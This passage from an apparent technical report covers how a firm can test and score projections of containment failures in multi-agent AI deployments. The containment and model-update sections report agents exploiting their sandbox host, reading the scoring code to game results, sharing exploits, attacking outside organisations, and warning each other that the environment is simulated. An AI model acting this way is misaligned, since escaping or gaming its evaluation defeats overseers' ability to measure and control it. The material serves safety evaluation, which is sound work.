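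The judge's errors can also favour one configuration. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and about 80% of the judge's verdicts are correct for both. Yet the measured failure rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. Layered controls might have a similar effect if, for instance, they fill the logs with blocked requests that look like attacks. The firm should therefore estimate t and f separately for every configuration.

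### Learning and model updates

Agents that remember an attack may resist the next one, as some did on Microsoft's internal platform. Resetting the copies prevents this if it clears message stores, shared files and caches as well as the agents' own memory. But a projection for a year of use has to allow for such learning. To test that projection, the firm can leave some copies running through a long series of attacks and count each series as a single run.

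An update to the underlying model can change the result more abruptly. In one of the steps that Slocum and colleagues rebuilt, GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents in only 2% of runs, even after seeing clear signs of them. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% of runs and often shared working exploits afterwards. A transmission rate measured with GLM 5.2 would be a poor estimate of the rate in a network that had upgraded to GLM 5.3.

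Model updates during an experiment can also distort a comparison. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their study with DeepSeek, the provider's label for the model differed between the groups that talked and the groups that didn't, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. Any difference between those groups could therefore come from the model instead of the conversation.

The firm should fix the model version if the provider allows it, and record the version in every run. It should mix the configurations throughout the test period so that an unnoticed update affects them all equally. The firm should publish the test dates and model versions with the result. After each later update, it can repeat a small set of runs, preferably stage trials, to see whether the old rates still hold.

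### Keeping the test contained

The experiment gives capable agents reasons and opportunities to break out, so it can cause the incidents it is meant to count. In July 2026, agents acted against outside organisations in both OpenAI's evaluation and AISI's partly misconfigured hacking exercise.

Even in the reconstruction by Slocum and colleagues, agents found a vulnerability in the commercial service that hosted their sandbox, downloaded the test's source code and read how the scoring worked. They concluded that asking other agents for help, the misbehaviour under study, would raise their score. Slocum and colleagues excluded the runs in which agents had read the code, which makes sense for measuring requests for help. A firm testing containment should count such runs as incidents, because excluding them would remove the most successful escapes.

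The risk of a real escape grows with the number of runs. If the seal around the copies has a 0.01% chance of failing in each run, the chance of at least one real escape is about 8.5% over 890 runs (445 for each of two configurations) and 81% over the 16,800 runs needed to compare weak controls with isolation alone. This is another reason to prefer stage trials, most of which can end before an agent reaches anything outside.

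Ozer and colleagues recommend treating the agents as hostile software and mapping every component they can reach, including package servers, caches and logging systems. What an agent can do matters more than what its task description allows, and an agent with no direct internet access may still reach the internet through a trusted service. Ozer and colleagues also want human approval before any action that can affect an outside system.

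However, a tight seal can lead agents to probe their surroundings, as OpenAI found in training. The firm can replace the internet with a simulated one that contains decoy organisations and worthless credentials, but agents may realise it is fake. On rare occasions, GLM 5.3 left notes warning other agents that their environment seemed simulated.

Reid and colleagues advise testing in stages that increase the exposure to possible harm. The firm could start by testing single stages of a run in a fully sealed copy, continue to full runs against decoys, and connect a copy to real services only if the earlier results justify it. Someone outside the red team should have the authority to stop a run, and any traffic to an unapproved address should stop it automatically. The firm has to decide in advance how to count the runs it stops. If it stops agents that are about to escape and records those runs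 as clean, the test's safety measures will make the deployed system look safer than it is.

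## How should the results be scored and the model corrected?

When the firm opens its sealed projections, it has a projected incident rate and an actual incident count for each set of controls. The two will rarely match exactly, and whether the difference matters depends on how the firm wants to use the model.

### Rankings, directions and rates

If the firm wants to choose between controls, it should count how many pairs of configurations the model put in the right order. Four configurations make six pairs. A random ranking gets all six right one time in 24, so a perfect ranking is only moderate evidence. The evidence is even weaker for the containment model, because only the order of isolation alone and monitoring alone was in doubt, and a random guess gets that right half the time.

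To decide whether to release a new version, the firm may only need to know whether it will fail more or less often than the old one. The score is then the share of changes in failure rate whose direction the model predicted correctly. Small changes are hard to predict and often don't matter, so it makes sense to score large ones separately, as Williams and colleagues did.

If the firm needs the rate itself, it can measure the projection's error by dividing the larger of the projected and observed rates by the smaller. A result of 2 means the projection was either twice or half the observed rate. The table applies this multiplicative error to two invented models.

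| Controls | Incidents in 1,000 runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 (4.0%) | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Isolation alone | 24 (2.4%) | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Monitoring alone | 16 (1.6%) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Layered | 8 (0.8%) | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Largest multiplicative error | | 8 | 1.4 |

Model A ranks the controls perfectly, but all its rates are eight times too low. If the firm would deploy at any risk below 1%, Model A would lead it to approve all four configurations, three of which had incident rates above 1%. Model B would lead it to approve only layered controls. Model B ranks two configurations in the reverse of their observed order, but this is only weak evidence against it, because two configurations with the same true rate would differ by at least eight incidents about one time in five.

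The ratio can't be calculated when there are no incidents, because that would mean dividing by zero. Williams and colleagues solve this by adding half an incident to the count and one to the number of runs. No incidents in 1,000 runs then gives a rate of 0.05%, which makes a projection of 0.301% look six times too high. But by the rule of three, a true rate as high as 0.3% is compatible with that result, so the firm should publish the incident count along with the ratio.

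### Scoring a probability

A model may also give each run its own probability, for example because some tasks are harder than others. The firm then needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. If the true rate is 0.3%, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.006, while a forecast of zero has an average penalty of only 0.003. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) showed in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a betting-style score used by seismologists is improper when three or more forecasts compete, because each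 forecast's score depends on the others. Under that score, if three consultants projected 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%, and the true rate was 0.3%, the consultant who projected 0.2% would on average beat the one who correctly projected 0.3%.

The two most common proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = average of −ln p for runs with an incident and −ln(1 − p) for runs without

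Here p is the projected probability, and y is 1 if there was an incident and 0 if not. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, although some authors reverse the sign. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

For rare events they behave very differently. The next table gives the expected total penalty over 1,000 runs when the true rate is 0.3%.

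| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.000 | infinite |
| 0.03% | 2.998 | 24.6 |
| 0.3% (correct) | 2.991 | 20.4 |
| 0.7% | 3.007 | 21.9 |
| 3% | 3.720 | 40.9 |

If incidents occur in 0.3% of runs, a forecast that they never happen has an expected Brier score only 0.3% worse than that of the correct forecast. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that a wrong forecast adds the square of its error to the expected penalty, however common the event is. A forecast of 0% therefore adds 0.003², or nine millionths per run. The randomness of the outcomes adds over 300 times as much, even for a perfect forecast.

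Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above twice the true rate, which is why 0% beats 0.7% in the table. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers such results so counterintuitive that forecasters should abandon the score. For some purposes, though, the results make sense. If an incident costs $10 million, the true expected loss is $30,000 per run. A forecast of 0.7% overstates that loss by $40,000, while a forecast of 0% understates it by $30,000. But a firm that believed the 0% forecast would have no reason to pay for controls, so the logarithmic score is the better choice for a safety claim.

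Neither score makes up for a shortage of incidents. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts for a map of 10,000 cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other 0.033%. They used confidence intervals for the difference in scores. Both scores favoured the higher forecast if more than 12 cells had an earthquake and the lower one if fewer than two did. Counts from two to 12 were inconclusive. If 0.1% were exactly right, ten cells would have an earthquake on average, and the count would exceed 12 only about 21% of the time.

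Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores between groups with different event rates. A forecast that gives the exact probability of an incident scores 0.024 at the rate projected for weak controls and 0.003 at the rate projected for layered controls. A model would therefore look eight times better under layered controls only because incidents are rarer there.

### Updating one stage by hand

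If a rate is wrong, trials of single stages can help correct it. Suppose analysts judged that an agent under weak controls has a 50% chance of escaping from its test environment, and they gave this judgment the weight of ten trials. A Beta(5, 5) distribution expresses this, because its two parameters work like five escapes and five failures already observed. Testers then start 40 attempts at this stage and count six escapes and 34 failures. Bayes' rule says to add these to the parameters:

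Beta(5 + 6, 5 + 34) = Beta(11, 39)

The new mean is 11/50, or 22%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 34%. It is above the observed 15% because the original judgment still counts as ten of the 50 trials. If the analysts had given that judgment the weight of 100 trials, the mean would be 40%. They should therefore fix the weight in the sealed file before anyone sees the results.

If Beta(5, 5) had fairly described what the analysts knew, there would have been only about a 2% chance of six or fewer escapes in 40 attempts. They should find out why their judgment was so far off, because they may have made the same mistake at other stages.

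In the containment model's average case under weak controls, the other four stages have probabilities of 0.36, 0.46, 0.32 and 0.75. Updating the escape probability from 0.50 to 0.22 lowers the chance of an incident from 2.0% to 0.87%. Uncertainty in the escape probability alone gives an interval of 0.5% to 1.4%, but this treats the other four probabilities as known. If they were each as uncertain as the updated escape probability, and all the errors were independent, the standard error of the product would be about 63% of its value instead of 26%.

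The 40 attempts tested only weak isolation. To update the projection for layered controls without more trials, the firm has to rely on the model's equation for escape. It can lower the equation's constant term until the equation gives an escape probability of 0.22 for the average case under weak controls. This also lowers the probability under layered controls from 0.35 to 0.12, and the whole projection from 0.23% to 0.08%. But those reductions are right only if the equation weights isolation correctly, which the firm can't check with these trials.

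### Keeping structural error separate

If the equation itself is wrong, better parameter values may not help. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, deal with this by adding a separate term for the model's error. In the notation that O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, uses,

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the model's output under conditions x with parameters θ, and ε is random noise. The discrepancy term, δ(x), is the gap between the model and reality that remains even with the right parameters. It can vary with the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it as a Gaussian process, which in effect assumes that the model's error is similar under similar conditions.

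O'Hagan uses a simple machine to show what happens without this term. In the model, work equals β times effort, and the true β is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and the lost share grows with effort. An analyst who fits the model to efforts between 2 and 6 gets a β of about 0.53, and more data only makes the analyst more certain of this wrong value.

At an effort of 1, the machine does 0.62 units of work. The model predicts 0.65 with the true β, which is 5% too high, and 0.53 with the fitted β, which is 15% too low. Fitting adjusted β to account for friction, so the model now subtracts a large loss even where there is hardly any friction.

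The same can happen with agents. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and when any of them succeeds, half of the others copy the method from a message board. On average, 4.8 agents get out per run. A model that omits messages projects only 0.1, so an analyst raises each agent's chance to 4.8% to match the test. If the firm then blocks messages, the true average falls to 0.1, but the tuned model still projects 4.8. If the firm leaves the board open and expands to 1,000 agents, the true average rises to 317, while the tuned model projects 48.

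With a discrepancy term, the analyst would keep the chance at 0.1% and record that the model's prediction is 4.7 agents too low for groups of 100 that share a board. Nobody would then expect that correction to apply after the firm blocks messages.

The test data can't separate the chance from the discrepancy. A 0.1% chance with a discrepancy of 4.7 percentage points fits the test as well as a 4.8% chance with no discrepancy. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the analyst's initial assumptions about the discrepancy can influence the parameter estimates no matter how much data is collected. Testing under several conditions helps, according to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025). Here, a few runs with the message board switched off would separate the two.

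The term also works better for filling gaps between tests than for predicting beyond them. In the machine example, O'Hagan had data for efforts up to 4. His predictions at an effort of 1.5 were good and improved with more data, but more data did not help at an effort of 6. Far from the tested conditions, the method has no information about the discrepancy and uses the fitted model alone.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the machine's true β only when they built in realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, the discrepancy is assumed to be zero at no effort and to grow more negative as effort rises. A firm could similarly assume that messages between agents have no effect when there is only one agent and more effect as the group grows. For rare incidents, it should apply the correction to the log-odds instead of the rate, since subtracting half a percentage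 point from 0.3% would give a negative probability.

### Estimating a safety factor

The safety factor proposed by Reid and colleagues is a cruder correction, and they give no formula for its size, n.

A firm with a record of past projections could estimate n by dividing each observed rate by the projected one and choosing a factor that covers most of the results. For example, Williams and colleagues list 27 forecasts of disallowed content across three model releases. The observed rates were 0.6 to 4.0 times the forecasts, with a median of 1.4. A factor of 2.5 would have covered 24 of the 27. A factor of 4.1, enough to cover all 18 forecasts in the first two releases, would also have covered all nine in the third.

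It would not have covered the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking in that third release, so a factor estimated from one kind of failure may be much too small for another.

A longer record makes the worst past miss a more reliable bound on the next one. If future misses resemble past ones, the chance that the next will be worse than the worst of k earlier misses is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 50% after one forecast and 5% after 19 comparable ones. Forecasts for the same release share some of their errors, so the 27 above provide less protection than 27 independent ones would. Without such a record for multi-agent incidents, any factor applied to the consultant's 0.3% is still a guess.

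A multiplier can't correct a simulated rate of zero, because the result is still zero. More runs will help if the simulation produced no incidents because it had too few runs, but not if it has no path to a particular failure, as with the proxy chain in the containment model. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures with adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions instead of repeating ordinary simulations many times.

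A missing path can also make a scaled projection misleading when the simulated rate is above zero. Suppose the modelled path causes incidents in 0.3% of runs and an unknown path causes them in another 2%, for a true total of 2.3%. Multiplying the simulated rate by 7.7 makes the projection match that total. If the firm then halves the risk on the path it knows about, the corrected model projects 1.15%. The firm believes it has halved its total risk, but the true rate has only fallen to 2.15%.

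### Deciding what to do with the model

Before the test, the firm should write down which results will lead to which decision. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away errors. It should also allow for bad luck. If each of four configurations has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will look wrong 19% of the time even when the model is right, so a single narrow miss is a reason to do more runs before changing the model.

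The firm can keep the model if every error is within the limit set in the sealed file and the test was large enough to detect a larger error. Twenty clean runs, for instance, would be far too few for a 1% limit.

Model A in the table needs recalibration because all its rates are too low by the same factor. Multiplying them by eight would fit the results, but the runs used to calibrate the model could not also validate it. The firm can set aside half the runs in advance for the final check. If stage trials show that only one stage is wrong, the firm should update only that stage.

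A model needs a new structure if its error changes with the conditions. In the message-board example, the original model is right when the firm blocks messages and 48 times too low when it doesn't. No single value for the escape probability fits both cases, so the firm has to add messages to the model. It should also restructure the model if the logs show incidents along a path that the model lacks, even if the total happens to match. Reid and colleagues advise investigating any such discrepancy before moving on to a more exposed stage of testing.

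Restructuring the model takes time, and the new version will need its own test. Until then, the firm can restrict the model to the conditions in which it performed well, such as groups of up to 100 agents with messages blocked and the same version of the underlying language model. This is a minor limitation if the deployment stays within those conditions. If the firm wants to run 1,000 agents that can message one another, it has no usable projection and should test at that scale before stating the risk.
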